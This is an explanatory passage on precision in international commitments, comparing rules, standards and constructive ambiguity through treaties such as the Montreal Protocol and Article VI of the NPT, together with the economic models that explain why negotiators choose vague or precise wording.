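# Precision in international commitments: rules, standards and constructive ambiguity

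## What makes an international commitment precise or vague?

States make commitments to one another in treaties, resolutions of international bodies and political declarations. Negotiators choose how tightly the wording defines what each state must do. They can write a number and a date, or a general test, such as "reasonable measures", and leave its application for later. They can also settle on wording that each side reads differently, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity. Scholars discuss this choice as a question of precision. It comes up in arms control, trade and environmental law, and lately in artificial intelligence, where governments have made promises about "frontier AI" without a common definition of the term.

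Suppose two states share a cod fishery. They might agree that each will land no more than 10,000 tonnes of cod in a calendar year. An inspector with the landing records could settle most disputes about this limit, though the states might still disagree about whether to weigh the fish whole or gutted, or whether to count cod thrown back dead. They might agree instead that each state will take reasonable measures to keep the stock healthy. Allowing unlimited fishing while the stock collapsed would plainly break that promise and closing the fishery for ten years would plainly keep it, but nearly everything a real government would do lies in between. Or they might write that "the parties shall hold their catch of cod to 10,000 tonnes a year". This could mean exactly 10,000 tonnes each or exactly 10,000 tonnes between them, and the first reading allows twice as much fishing as the second.

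### A scale of precision

The usual starting point is *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper by political scientists and lawyers on how far international arrangements resemble law. The paper defines a rule as precise when it specifies clearly what a state must do in a given set of circumstances, including both the aim and the means. Precision narrows the scope for reasonable interpretation, though someone who tries hard enough can find a second reading of almost any rule. The paper also applies the idea to whole sets of rules, since two clear clauses that contradict each other leave a state as unsure of what it must do as one vague clause would.

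Abbott and colleagues rank the precision of commitments in five steps. The most precise are determinate rules, which raise only narrow issues of interpretation. The second step raises substantial but limited issues, and the third leaves broad areas of discretion. The fourth consists of standards, which have meaning only in relation to a specific situation. At the fifth, the text is so loose that nobody can determine whether a state's conduct complies. Abbott and colleagues concede that it is difficult to rank different wordings more than roughly. They mention an earlier researcher who scored treaties on a four-point scale of "concreteness" but never described the points.

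The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, contains one of the most precise kinds of commitment. Article 2A, in the text published by the UN Environment Programme, requires each party to ensure that from 1 January 1996 its yearly consumption of the listed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) "does not exceed zero". The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so the figure comes from factory and customs records and is not affected by the continued use of old refrigerators.

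Even this clause leaves some room. Parties may keep producing limited amounts for the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries, and the ban does not apply to uses that the parties agree are essential. The drafters capped production for domestic needs at a party's average output for that purpose in 1995 to 1997, with later cuts that reach zero in 2010. They did not define "essential", but they left the decision to the parties as a group, so no state can declare its own uses essential.

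Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is near the vague end of the range. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and bring about nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The article gives no deadline or number of warheads, and it doesn't specify which measures would count as effective. Abbott and colleagues cite it as an example of a clause that leaves states broad discretion, along with the duty to "provide for high labor standards" in the labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement.

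I would be too strong to put Article VI on the very lowest step, though.

A nuclear-armed party that refused for decades even to discuss reductions would be hard to defend on any reading, but the text does not specify how much negotiation is enough or how soon it must produce results. Precision is a property of clauses more than of whole treaties, and other parts of the same treaty are much more precise. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which settles almost every country's status without argument.

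### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by when their content is decided. In *Rules and Standards in International Law*, Bodansky (2003) describes a rule as a set of triggering facts and a legal result that follows from them. Whoever writes a rule decides its content in advance, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard, because a court or some other body largely decides what it requires afterward, when applying it to a particular driver on a particular road.

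Treaties often combine rules and standards. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community (EEC), contained a rule against price-fixing agreements between firms and a broader standard against agreements whose object or effect was to distort competition. According to Abbott and colleagues, the drafters named the bad conduct they could identify in advance and used general words for the rest.

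*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), an economic analysis of legal drafting, separates how finely a norm distinguishes between kinds of conduct from whether its content is set before or after people act. A rule can therefore be simple, and a standard can become detailed. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is set in advance but is crude, since it treats an ambulance and a joyrider alike. A court that applies "safe speed" over many years may eventually produce separate answers for ambulances, icy roads and heavy traffic, but the first drivers must act without them.

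A norm's precision can change after it is drafted. Bodansky observes that rules acquire exceptions that require judgement, and that standards become more precise as decisions accumulate. The EEC's vague competition articles became a detailed body of law because European courts and officials had the authority to specify what they meant. Most international standards have no institutions with that authority. Each state then decides for itself what its obligation means, which lawyers call auto-interpretation, and the standard may never acquire a settled meaning.

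### Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and silence

A text can leave a question open in several ways, and in everyday speech people call most of them "vague". Philosophers use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* (2002) reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. Such a term also has clear cases, but no sharp boundary between what it covers and what it does not.

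The objective of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, for example, is to hold greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Bodansky notes that the negotiators might instead have written a target such as 450 or 550 parts per million, but that agreement on a figure was politically impossible and would also have gone beyond what the science could support. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates cases that are borderline only because one way of checking cannot settle them from cases that no inquiry could settle, such as the maximum height of a short man. "Dangerous" has both problems, because research can show what harm a given concentration would do but not how much harm amounts to danger.

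A commitment is ambiguous when it has more than one distinct reading. Article VI of the NPT is ambiguous as well as vague, because a duty "to pursue negotiations" may be a duty to negotiate sincerely or a duty to negotiate until disarmament results. In an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) chose the stronger reading and found "an obligation to achieve a precise result". The judges agreed unanimously that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion. The opinion addressed the ambiguity but not the vagueness, since the treaty's phrase "at an early date" still sets no deadline. *The Meaning of Article VI*, a legal study of the clause, describes the nature and exact scope of its obligations as uncertain.

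A general term covers many kinds of case, but it can do so clearly, without being vague. The UN Charter's provisions on force do not name any weapon, and the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* explains that they apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon. A missile strike is therefore not a borderline case merely because the Charter does not mention missiles.

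When a treaty is silent on a subject, there is no term to interpret. The conference that drafted Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on the protection of war victims, held no substantive debate on nuclear weapons and put forward no specific solution. The International Court of Justice refused to draw any legal conclusion from the omission. It held that customary rules outside the treaty, which govern all means of combat, applied to nuclear weapons. A treaty's silence therefore does not amount to permission, though states may be tempted to treat it that way.

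### Precise texts can be weak, and they can be non-binding

A precise commitment can demand less than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below their normal speed. A sign that reads "drive slowly" brings them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 changes nothing. Precise drafting can also create exceptions and loopholes that weaken a rule. However, Abbott and colleagues caution that general wording usually lets states interpret their commitments in self-serving ways, so the driving example shows a possible case rather than a typical one.

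In the Montreal Protocol, too, the limits are about equally precise, while the burden on the parties goes from slight to total. Article 2A first caps annual consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level. The ceiling for July 1991 to December 1992 is 150 per cent of that level, which is the same annual rate because the period lasts eighteen months. The annual ceiling falls to 25 per cent from 1994 and to zero from 1996. Bodansky gives the example of a European protocol on sulphur pollution, whose required cut of 30 per cent was a clear rule but weak enough for most states to accept.

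Precision is also separate from legal force. Abbott and colleagues treat it as one of three dimensions along which arrangements vary, alongside obligation (whether the commitment is legally binding) and delegation (whether states have authorized a court, agency or other third party to interpret and apply it). The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on European security, was explicitly non-binding but fairly precise. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but most of its substantive commitments were general or only urged states to act. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added precise limits but gave outside bodies little authority.

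| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEC competition articles | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna ozone convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |

Abbott and colleagues give these ratings but warn that a choice between "high" and "low" hides the cases in between. In their text, they call the Helsinki accord only "moderately precise". Precision and bindingness are also less independent in practice than in theory. They cite a US State Department manual according to which very general undertakings, with no criteria for performance, often reflect an intention not to be legally bound. A reader may therefore take vagueness as evidence that a commitment is not binding, even though neither entails the other.

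Vague wording gives states freedom when they interpret their own duties, but that freedom passes to a court if states have delegated the final say to it. At the 1998 Rome conference on an international criminal court, the United States wanted to avoid delegating broad authority, so it pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each offence.

### How lawyers read a treaty

*Article 31*, a legal commentary on the main rule of treaty interpretation, starts from the observation that no human drafter can produce a text that never raises doubt about its scope or meaning. Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the rules for resolving such doubts.

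Article 31 requires the reader to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The reader must also consider later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law. If the parties intended a term to have a special meaning, that meaning governs, so "consumption" of CFCs can exclude the use of a refrigerator.

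Under Article 32, a reader may use the negotiating records to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31. The records can determine the meaning only when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a result that is manifestly absurd or unreasonable.

Article VI of the NPT shows how much room these rules leave. The ordinary meaning of "pursue" favours the weaker duty, since a state can pursue something without achieving it. The preamble supports both readings. In one passage the parties declare their intention to end the arms race "at the earliest possible date", and in another they place the elimination of nuclear arsenals under a treaty on general and complete disarmament, a far more distant prospect. The International Court of Justice chose the stronger reading without working through these steps. It stated its conclusion, then invoked the principle of good faith and a long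 series of General Assembly resolutions. The Court was also giving an advisory opinion, which offers legal advice to the body that requested it and does not settle a dispute between states, so it did not rule against any government that prefers the weaker reading.

The parties could settle the matter by a later agreement, perhaps at one of the NPT's review conferences, which normally meet every five years. Recent conferences have struggled to reach agreement. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each broken down over a single regional issue. Six months after the 2026 conference, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still listed disarmament among the subjects that divide the parties.

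The Vienna rules are probably better at resolving ambiguity than vagueness. Context or drafting history may show which of two readings the parties intended, but neither is likely to show when "early" ends, because the parties may never have had a cutoff in mind.

A treaty is also harder to interpret when it has authentic texts in several languages. Under Article 33, each authentic text has equal authority unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one prevails, and the reader presumes that the terms have the same meaning in each. If the ordinary methods of interpretation don't resolve a difference, the reader adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The NPT has five authentic texts, in English, Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese, so an argument based on the English verb "pursue" has to be tested against the other four. The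 Court faced a minor version of this problem in 1996, when the English and French texts of the General Assembly's question may have differed. It found no need to rule on the difference because the question's real objective was clear.

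## When does a rule serve states better than a standard?

The drafters of Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided a fight over warhead numbers, and lawyers have argued about the clause ever since. Kaplow's economic analysis treats the choice between a rule and a standard as largely a choice about when to have such arguments. Rules tend to take more work to write, because drafters settle their content in advance, and standards tend to take more work to apply.

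### Drafting costs and running costs

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule takes 100 units of effort to draft and 1 unit to apply to each case, while a standard takes 10 to draft and 10 to apply. The rule takes 90 more units to draft but saves 9 on every case, so after ten cases each has taken 110 units. Beyond ten cases, the rule takes less total effort. In general, the break-even number of cases is the extra effort of drafting the rule divided by the effort it saves per case.

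This assumes that the rule lasts. If circumstances change so fast that the drafters must rewrite it after every five cases, the result is different.

| Cases | Standard | Rule drafted once | Rule redrafted every five cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 105 | 105 |
| 10 | 110 | 110 | 210 |
| 20 | 210 | 120 | 420 |
| 50 | 510 | 150 | 1,050 |

The redrafted rule costs 21 units per case however many cases arise, so it always costs more than the standard. With these figures, each version of the rule would have to last for at least twelve cases to cost less in the long run, which is the basic difficulty with numerical limits on a fast-changing technology.

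A "case" here includes any occasion when private parties apply a law to their own conduct, as well as disputes that reach a court. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012), a later restatement of the analysis, counts the costs of both. A tribunal may never hear a dispute about the cod limit, but every skipper considering one more trip in December needs to know whether the quota is full. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a norm when they can easily find out what it requires. A standard whose content is settled only after they have acted has less effect on what they do.

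Rules are most useful when the same situation recurs often. Bodansky repeats some of Kaplow's examples, such as traffic law, workplace safety and income tax, where a single provision may apply to millions of people. If cases are rare and differ from one another, deciding them as they arise may take less effort than drafting a rule that anticipates every relevant difference.

Although treaties govern fewer than two hundred states, many of their provisions apply often enough to justify the effort of making a rule, because they reach below the level of governments. The international rules on the construction and equipment of oil tankers apply to each ship, and a tariff commitment applies to each consignment that crosses the border. By contrast, a provision on when a state may go to war in self-defence seldom applies, and the facts differ each time.

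### Errors and discretion

Besides taking work to draft and apply, a rule sometimes gives the wrong answer, because it picks out a few facts in advance and ignores the rest. The limit of 10,000 tonnes of cod is over-inclusive in a year when the stock is booming and fleets could safely take more, and under-inclusive in a year when the stock is collapsing and even 5,000 tonnes would be too much. A duty to keep the stock healthy would fit both years.

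Suppose that in the invented example the rule gives a wrong answer in one case out of twenty, the standard gives none, and each error costs 50 units. Errors then add 2.5 units per case to the cost of the rule, and the break-even point moves from ten cases to about fourteen. If the rule is wrong in one case out of five, it costs 11 units per case to run, against 10 for the standard, and never becomes cheaper. The risk of wrong answers is greatest when drafters have little experience of the subject. Bodansky cites the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who warned in a 1934 case about railway crossings that rules go wrong most often when they do not grow out of established practice.

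A standard also adapts more easily than a rule. If a safety law requires a particular device and somebody invents a better one, the legislature has to amend the law. A duty of "reasonable care" can be reinterpreted to include the new device.

Standards can also lead to errors, because somebody has to apply them. People who cannot tell in advance what a standard requires need more legal advice, get into more disputes and settle fewer of them. An official with wide discretion may treat like cases differently or follow private preferences, and a rule makes such abuse harder because it prescribes one result for a given set of facts. A democratic argument for rules is that a court that fills in an open standard makes law that no elected body has approved. Some political theorists see a benefit in this, because judges who apply a standard must give reasons for their decisions and cannot claim that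 the law left them no choice.

Whether a rule serves states better than a standard depends a great deal on who applies it. These arguments about discretion all assume that someone other than the state whose conduct is in question will apply it, but in international affairs there is often nobody else to do so.

### What changes between states

In a 2003 essay that he labelled a preliminary draft, Bodansky set out to extend the debate over rules and standards from domestic to international law. He argues that the same factors apply, but that states differ from citizens in ways that change how much each factor matters.

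Unlike a legislature that sets a speed limit, which mainly restrains other people, a government that negotiates a treaty is restraining itself, and this gives it mixed motives. It wants precise duties for the other parties, so that they cannot evade them, and loose duties for itself, but the same words usually have to apply to both. *Rules vs. Standards in International Environmental Law* (2004) makes the same point about effectiveness: states presumably prefer effective norms when they worry about compliance by others, and less effective ones when they worry about their own freedom of action.

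States also need one another's consent. A parliamentary majority can outvote a minority, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and negotiators usually work by consensus. States can agree more easily on a standard because it postpones the hard choices. A weak rule can also secure agreement, though it makes it more obvious who won. States that want something stricter can also make a treaty without the reluctant ones, as the supporters of the Ottawa Convention on landmines did.

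In domestic law, the choice between a rule and a standard depends partly on how far lawmakers trust the courts, and lawmakers who distrust judges write rules. Most treaties have no judge to apply them, so each state interprets the text for its own conduct, a practice called auto-interpretation. This makes a standard attractive to a government thinking mainly about itself, since it can adopt the reading that suits it.

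Bodansky uses self-defence as an example. In the nineteenth-century dispute over the steamer *Caroline*, the American secretary of state Daniel Webster described a right to use force when the need was immediate and overwhelming and left no alternative. That is a standard, and a government that wants to fight can usually persuade itself that the need is overwhelming. Article 51 of the UN Charter instead makes the right depend on whether an armed attack has occurred. This leaves states less to dispute, though they can still disagree about whether a border raid or a cyberattack is an armed attack.

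If states prefer rules when they think as lawmakers and standards when they think as subjects of the law, Bodansky's theory can explain either choice after the fact. He plausibly takes the prevalence of standards in international law as a sign that states value their freedom of action, but he gives no independent way to predict which motive will dominate in a given negotiation.

### Arms control and the laws of war

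The case for a rule is firmer when a bargain is worth keeping only if the other side keeps it too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would gain if both held back, but would gain more by cheating while the other held back. Bodansky argues that states in this position will not act until they know what the others will do, so they need a rule that specifies in advance what each side owes.

Suppose that two rivals with 1,000 missiles each agree to make "substantial reductions". The first scraps 300. The second scraps 50 and declares that 5 per cent is substantial. The first state has no clear breach to complain of, and it now has 250 fewer missiles than its rival. If its generals foresee this, they will recommend scrapping 50 as well, or none. If the agreement instead required each state to go down to 700 missiles by the end of the year, either could still cheat, but a state that kept 950 could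 not claim to have complied.

A numerical limit on missiles helps only if each side can count the other's. Arms control suits rules partly because launchers and warheads are fairly uniform objects, and inspectors can count many of them. But rules can still leave gaps. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on adding warheads.

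Bodansky extends the argument to the environment. He thinks a duty to take "reasonable measures" against greenhouse gases would probably produce little action, because no government would bear the cost without knowing what its competitors would do. He cites a survey that found that most international environmental norms are standards, but that states increasingly use rules to limit quantities, such as emissions. This is roughly what one would expect, since one state's effort depends most on another's when they are limiting emissions.

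In the laws of war, the central norms on how armies may fight are standards. The principle of proportionality, for example, forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Bodansky attributes this reliance on standards to how much the facts vary and how high the stakes are. In his example, a rule against bombing chemical factories would rightly stop most such attacks, which would poison the surroundings for little military gain. But it would also forbid attacks on a factory that is vital to the enemy's war effort, or on one that holds so few chemicals that the pollution would be slight. Military officials therefore prefer general principles that let a commander weigh all the facts.

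The argument that situations vary too much for a rule is sound but limited. The argument that the stakes are too high for a rule is weaker. Serious errors are a reason to prefer whichever form produces fewer of them, and a commander under fire may misjudge proportionality more often than a crude rule would give the wrong result. It also matters that military officials are making the case, because a rule would remove their discretion, and their own side is usually the first to judge whether they used it well.

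The prediction does not hold for all the laws of war, either. The rules on the treatment of prisoners of war and medical personnel, which lawyers call Geneva law, are often very precise. Bodansky notes this without explaining it, but the cost analysis suggests a reason. An army may hold tens of thousands of prisoners, and their situation is much the same in every camp because all are disarmed and need food, shelter and medical care. Few of them pose a military dilemma like the chemical factory's. Reciprocity probably matters as well, because each side usually has soldiers in the other's hands. So the similarity of the cases and the degree to which each side's conduct depends on the other's are better guides than whether the subject is peace or war.

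### The anomaly of trade and human rights

A state that accepts a standard interpreted by an independent tribunal may later lose a case on grounds it did not foresee. Bodansky therefore expects states to prefer rules wherever third parties interpret the text, much as companies prefer contracts that spell out their obligations. His example is the climate negotiations that followed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialized countries. The Clinton administration wanted a strong compliance system with third-party dispute settlement, but it proposed that the consequences of a breach follow automatically, so that the new compliance committee would have no discretion.

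Trade law and human rights law rely heavily on standards, even though both fields have third-party interpreters. World trade law contains precise tariff ceilings, but it also forbids "disguised restrictions on international trade" and requires governments to treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones. The main global treaty on civil and political rights contains rules against executing pregnant women and imposing the death penalty for crimes committed under the age of 18. But it also prohibits cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and most of its other guarantees are equally open-ended. Bodansky concedes that this is an anomaly. He suggests, as what he calls a very partial explanation, that the states in these regimes may be more alike than those in the climate talks and may trust the tribunals more.

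That explanation is not very convincing for trade, where the membership takes in most of the world's economies, rich and poor. For human rights, two other explanations seem at least as good. The first is that the third party interpreting the commitment is sometimes weak. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, notes that the committee under the civil and political rights treaty can ask for reports, review them and comment. A government risks little by letting such a body interpret an open phrase. This does not account for the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the states concerned. The second explanation, which comes from Bodansky's own list of factors, is that reciprocity is weak. A government does not start or stop torturing its prisoners because a neighbour has done so, and this weakens one of the main reasons for insisting on a rule.

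In a research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2011), the economist Giovanni Maggi observes that most disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) concern vague provisions or questions the agreement does not cover, rather than clearly specified obligations. He suggests that one role of the WTO's court may be to "complete" an incomplete agreement.

### Agreements that are incomplete on purpose

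*Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (Horn, Maggi and Staiger, 2010) assumes that trade agreements are costly to write. It finds that the best possible agreement may well be incomplete, even if the negotiators are careful and honest, because some clauses are not worth the trouble of negotiating.

Suppose that a clause covering a sudden collapse in the price of steel would cost 5 units to negotiate and would save the parties 30 if the collapse happened. If the chance of a collapse is one in ten, the clause saves 3 units on average, less than it costs to negotiate, so the parties should leave it out. If the chance is one in three, it saves 10 on average and they should include it. The gaps in the final text result from this calculation, which depends on what is being traded and how uncertain the future is.

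An agreement can be incomplete because it is rigid, as when it fixes a tariff and makes no allowance for changed circumstances, or because it gives governments discretion by leaving a policy out. Horn and colleagues argue that the costs of contracting help to explain several features of real trade agreements. A government that wants to protect its farmers without raising tariffs can use taxes, subsidies, labelling rules, health inspections and much else, and negotiators could not list every measure in advance. A general ban on discrimination against imports covers all of these in one sentence, but it leaves more to argue about later.

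An incomplete commitment can still be precise. A flat tariff of 5 per cent with no exceptions is precise, but it is incomplete because it does not adjust to any change in the market. The model explains why states would rationally leave matters unsettled, but it does not by itself explain why they would adopt an open standard that a tribunal can develop rather than leave the treaty silent.

Guzman adds a reason why states might not want a commitment to be as strict as possible. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other party, but a state that breaks a treaty loses reputation that nobody else gains, so the parties as a group are worse off. They know when they negotiate that some of them may default, so they may choose a design that makes a breach less likely to be punished, even though this weakens the incentive to comply. Guzman applies this to the choice of a non-binding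 form and to the absence of courts and monitoring. Vague wording could have the same effect, since a breach that nobody can establish does little harm to a state's reputation.

### A model of vagueness and participation

*Agree to Disagree* (Kassab, 2020) models vagueness directly and contains a similar idea. It considers an environmental agreement among countries that differ in institutional capacity, meaning how much pollution a government cuts for a given effort. A country where many firms evade tax, for example, needs a higher carbon tax to reach the same reduction. Each country knows its own capacity but only the distribution of the others'. All countries value a cleaner environment equally, and each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last.

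The negotiators bargain over how precise the text should be, from 0, where almost any policy counts as compliance, to 1, where the text is perfectly clear. A moderator who represents the aims of the agreement chooses the level. The moderator wants the countries to cut as much pollution as is best for them collectively, but also wants to avoid the embarrassment of breaches, which are easier to see when the text is precise. Each government then proposes a policy, considering its voters at home and its reputation abroad, and a representative voter, roughly the median voter, decides whether to ratify.

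A country acting on its own would make an effort of *e*. If *n* countries ratify, full cooperation would require each to make an effort of *n* times *e*, because each would take account of the benefit to all the others. A country of average capacity covers a share *ar*/(1 + *ar*) of the distance between these two levels, where *a* is the precision of the text and *r* is the weight that the government gives to its reputation relative to opinion at home.

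With ten ratifiers and a government that gives equal weight to its reputation and its voters, a completely vague text leaves the country's effort at *e*, and a perfectly precise one raises it to 5.5*e*. If the government cares nine times as much about its reputation as about its voters, a perfectly precise text still raises effort only to 9.1*e*. In this model, precision works only through outside pressure, so it has no effect on a government that does not mind being caught.

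A more precise text also attracts fewer countries if their capacities are evenly spread. Those with low capacity would need a great deal of effort to reach the common level, and those with high capacity gain little from conforming to it. For 100 countries whose capacities range evenly from 50*e* below the average to 50*e* above it, with equal weights on reputation and domestic opinion, Kassab's equilibrium condition gives about 31 ratifiers when precision is one third and about 15 when the text is perfectly precise.

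The effect can reverse when countries are similar. If most have high capacity, or a large majority have low capacity, a more precise text can bring in more members. Each country expects others like it to join, and each new member raises the effort required of everyone. Kassab concludes that talks among similar countries, whether rich or poor, are more likely to produce agreements that are both precise and widely joined. When capacities are evenly spread, the best text becomes vaguer as the moderator's fear of visible non-compliance grows.

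These results need some caution because more members do not necessarily mean less pollution. In the evenly spread case, the model's formulas imply that extra members may not reduce pollution at all. The ratifying countries are spread evenly around the capacity level at which the agreement requires the same effort a country would make alone. Those below that level do more than they would have done otherwise and those above it do less, so the average ratifier makes no extra effort. This does not quite fit Kassab's assumptions, which were meant to rule out countries that reduce their effort when they join.

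Kassab's statistical analysis does not test the paper's main claim, that vagueness widens participation among dissimilar countries, because it has no measure of precision. Kassab used data on around 190 countries to examine which ones signed and ratified the Kyoto Protocol and the Rotterdam agreement on hazardous chemicals. Countries with larger economies were more likely to join, and those that depended more on industry were less likely. Kassab left measuring precision for later work, so for now the claim is a reasonable theoretical result with little evidence for or against it.

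### Do rules and standards turn into each other?

All of this assumes that rules and standards differ enough for the choice to matter. Some critical legal scholars, among whom Bodansky names Duncan Kennedy and Pierre Schlag, doubt that they do. Their doubt is understandable, because a rule can turn into a standard. In 1927 the US Supreme Court, in an opinion by Oliver Wendell Holmes, held that a driver at an unguarded railway crossing must stop and look. Seven years later, in the opinion by Cardozo, the court faced a case that the rule did not fit and required only reasonable caution. Standards can also turn into rules, as the EEC's competition articles did. If every rule is becoming a standard and vice versa, it may seem pointless to agonize over which to write.

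Bodansky accepts the observation and replies that the difference is one of degree. The cost analysis still holds, because it does not require rules and standards to be separate categories. Suppose the drafters in the earlier example could also write a mixed clause, such as a numerical limit with an exception for emergencies, which costs 40 units to draft and 5 to apply in each case. For ten cases, it costs 90 units, against 110 for either the pure rule or the pure standard. It is the cheapest option for anything from seven to fourteen cases. Drafters therefore have more options to compare, but they can still determine which is best.

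Rules and standards also need time and institutions to converge. The US Supreme Court could revise the rule for railway crossings because injured drivers kept bringing lawsuits. Most treaties have no such court, so the critics' point is weaker for them than for American law. It is strongest for regimes such as the WTO's, where judges have had many vague provisions to interpret.

Kennedy's *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976), which draws mainly on contract law, treats disputes over legal form and disputes over the substance of the law as two sides of a single conflict, and traces that conflict through 150 years of moral, economic and political argument. If Kennedy is right, nobody chooses between a rule and a standard on cost alone. In a cod fishery, for example, a state with a large modern fleet may call for "reasonable measures" and praise their flexibility, while a neighbour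 with small boats wants a fixed tonnage and stresses certainty. Each may sincerely believe in the merits of its preferred form, but they are also arguing over how to divide the catch.

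## How do negotiators use ambiguity to reach agreement?

The cod-fishing states' joint limit of 10,000 tonnes can be read in two ways, which could be a drafting slip. If both governments notice this and sign anyway, they are using constructive ambiguity.

### The Kissinger attribution

Writers usually credit the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, who ran much of American foreign policy from 1969 to 1977. But they seldom cite a speech, a document or even a year, so it is safer to treat the attribution as diplomatic folklore.

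There is much better evidence that Kissinger used the method. The Japan Times' *Beijing flubs art of ambiguity in Nobel affair* (2010) names Kissinger and Chinese leaders among those who practised it. In 1972 Kissinger and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, negotiated the Shanghai Communiqué, in which each government set out its position in its own paragraphs. In the American paragraphs, the United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and adds that it "does not challenge that position". Washington could explain that it had only reported an opinion held by others, while Beijing could treat the same words as acceptance. Kissinger did not claim to have invented even this formula, which his memoirs trace to a State Department planning paper from the 1950s.

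### Why both sides sign

Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to each of two states, apart from one disputed point. Losing that point reduces the agreement's value to a state by 10, and winning it adds nothing. If the text settles the point clearly, the winner gets 4 and the loser gets −6, so the loser refuses to sign. The winner cannot compensate the loser enough to change this, because the loser would need at least 6 and the winner has only 4 to give.

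Now suppose that the deal is worth 4 to each side and the text leaves a point unclear, but some later event is certain to force a decision that will cost the loser 10. If each side puts its chance of losing at 30 per cent, it expects the dispute to cost it 3, which leaves a gain of 1, so both sign. Their estimates cannot both be right, because one side will lose and the two chances must therefore add up to 100 per cent, not 60. Together they expect to gain 2, but they will lose 2, because the deal is worth 8 in total and the dispute will cost one of them 10. If both had put their chances of losing at 50 per cent, each would have expected to lose 1 and neither would have signed.

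The parties can also sign without overestimating their chances if the disputed point may never need to be decided. If there is an even chance that something will force a decision, a side that puts its chance of losing at 50 per cent expects the dispute to cost it 2.5, which leaves it an expected gain of 1.5 from signing. The two sides' expected gains add up to 3, and this time the total is consistent, because the deal is worth 8 and the dispute will cost 5 on average.

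| A side's chance of losing, if the point is forced | Certain to be forced | Even chance | One chance in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1 | +2.5 | +3.25 |
| 50% | −1 | +1.5 | +2.75 |
| 70% | −3 | +0.5 | +2.25 |
| 100% | −6 | −1 | +1.5 |

A side signs whenever the chance that the point will ever have to be decided, multiplied by the chance of losing if it is, comes to less than 40 per cent. Even a government that is sure it would lose should sign if the point has only a one-in-four chance of ever having to be decided, because the product is then 25 per cent.

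Ambiguity can close a deal through mutual optimism or through deferral. Optimism produces agreements that one side will regret, while deferral can leave both sides better off on average. Outsiders have difficulty telling the two apart because a government rarely publishes its lawyers' estimate of how likely its reading is to prevail. Auto-interpretation, in which each state interprets its own obligations, makes deferral easier because years may pass before anything forces the two states to compare readings.

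The philosopher and diplomatic theorist Dražen Pehar comes close to the optimism case in *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?*, which treats the quarrel over the meaning of such a text as a conflict of beliefs and argues that only shared beliefs can assure the parties that the ambiguity will disappear. The figures above suggest that, when the point is certain to be forced, the parties have to converge after signing, because two states that already share a realistic belief have no deal.

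### Two audiences at home

A third motive for ambiguity is that each government can tell its own public that it won. Suppose this is worth 2 to each government. If both expect an even chance of losing on a point that will certainly have to be settled later, each now expects +1 from signing instead of −1, so they sign. The benefit goes at once to the ministers in office, while the loss comes later and may fall on their successors, so an ambiguous deal can benefit both governments even though it harms both countries.

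In their 1994 peace treaty, Israel and Jordan used an ambiguous phrase, recognizing each other's "rightful allocations" of water from the Jordan and Yarmouk rivers. Jordan's government could stress "rightful" and tell its people that Israel had accepted their rights, while Israel's government could stress "allocations" and describe a division of quantities. The two states also agreed to cooperate in finding another 50 million cubic metres a year for Jordan, but the treaty did not specify the source or who would pay.

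Constructive ambiguity works only while neither public pays much attention to the other government's speeches. It has been a guiding principle of the talks between Serbia and Kosovo since 2011, according to European Western Balkans' *“Constructive ambiguity” in the dialogue between Serbia and Kosovo* (2023). Within weeks of their March 2023 agreement at Ohrid, the two sides' officials and publics disagreed about what it obliged them to do.

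### A negotiator's catalogue

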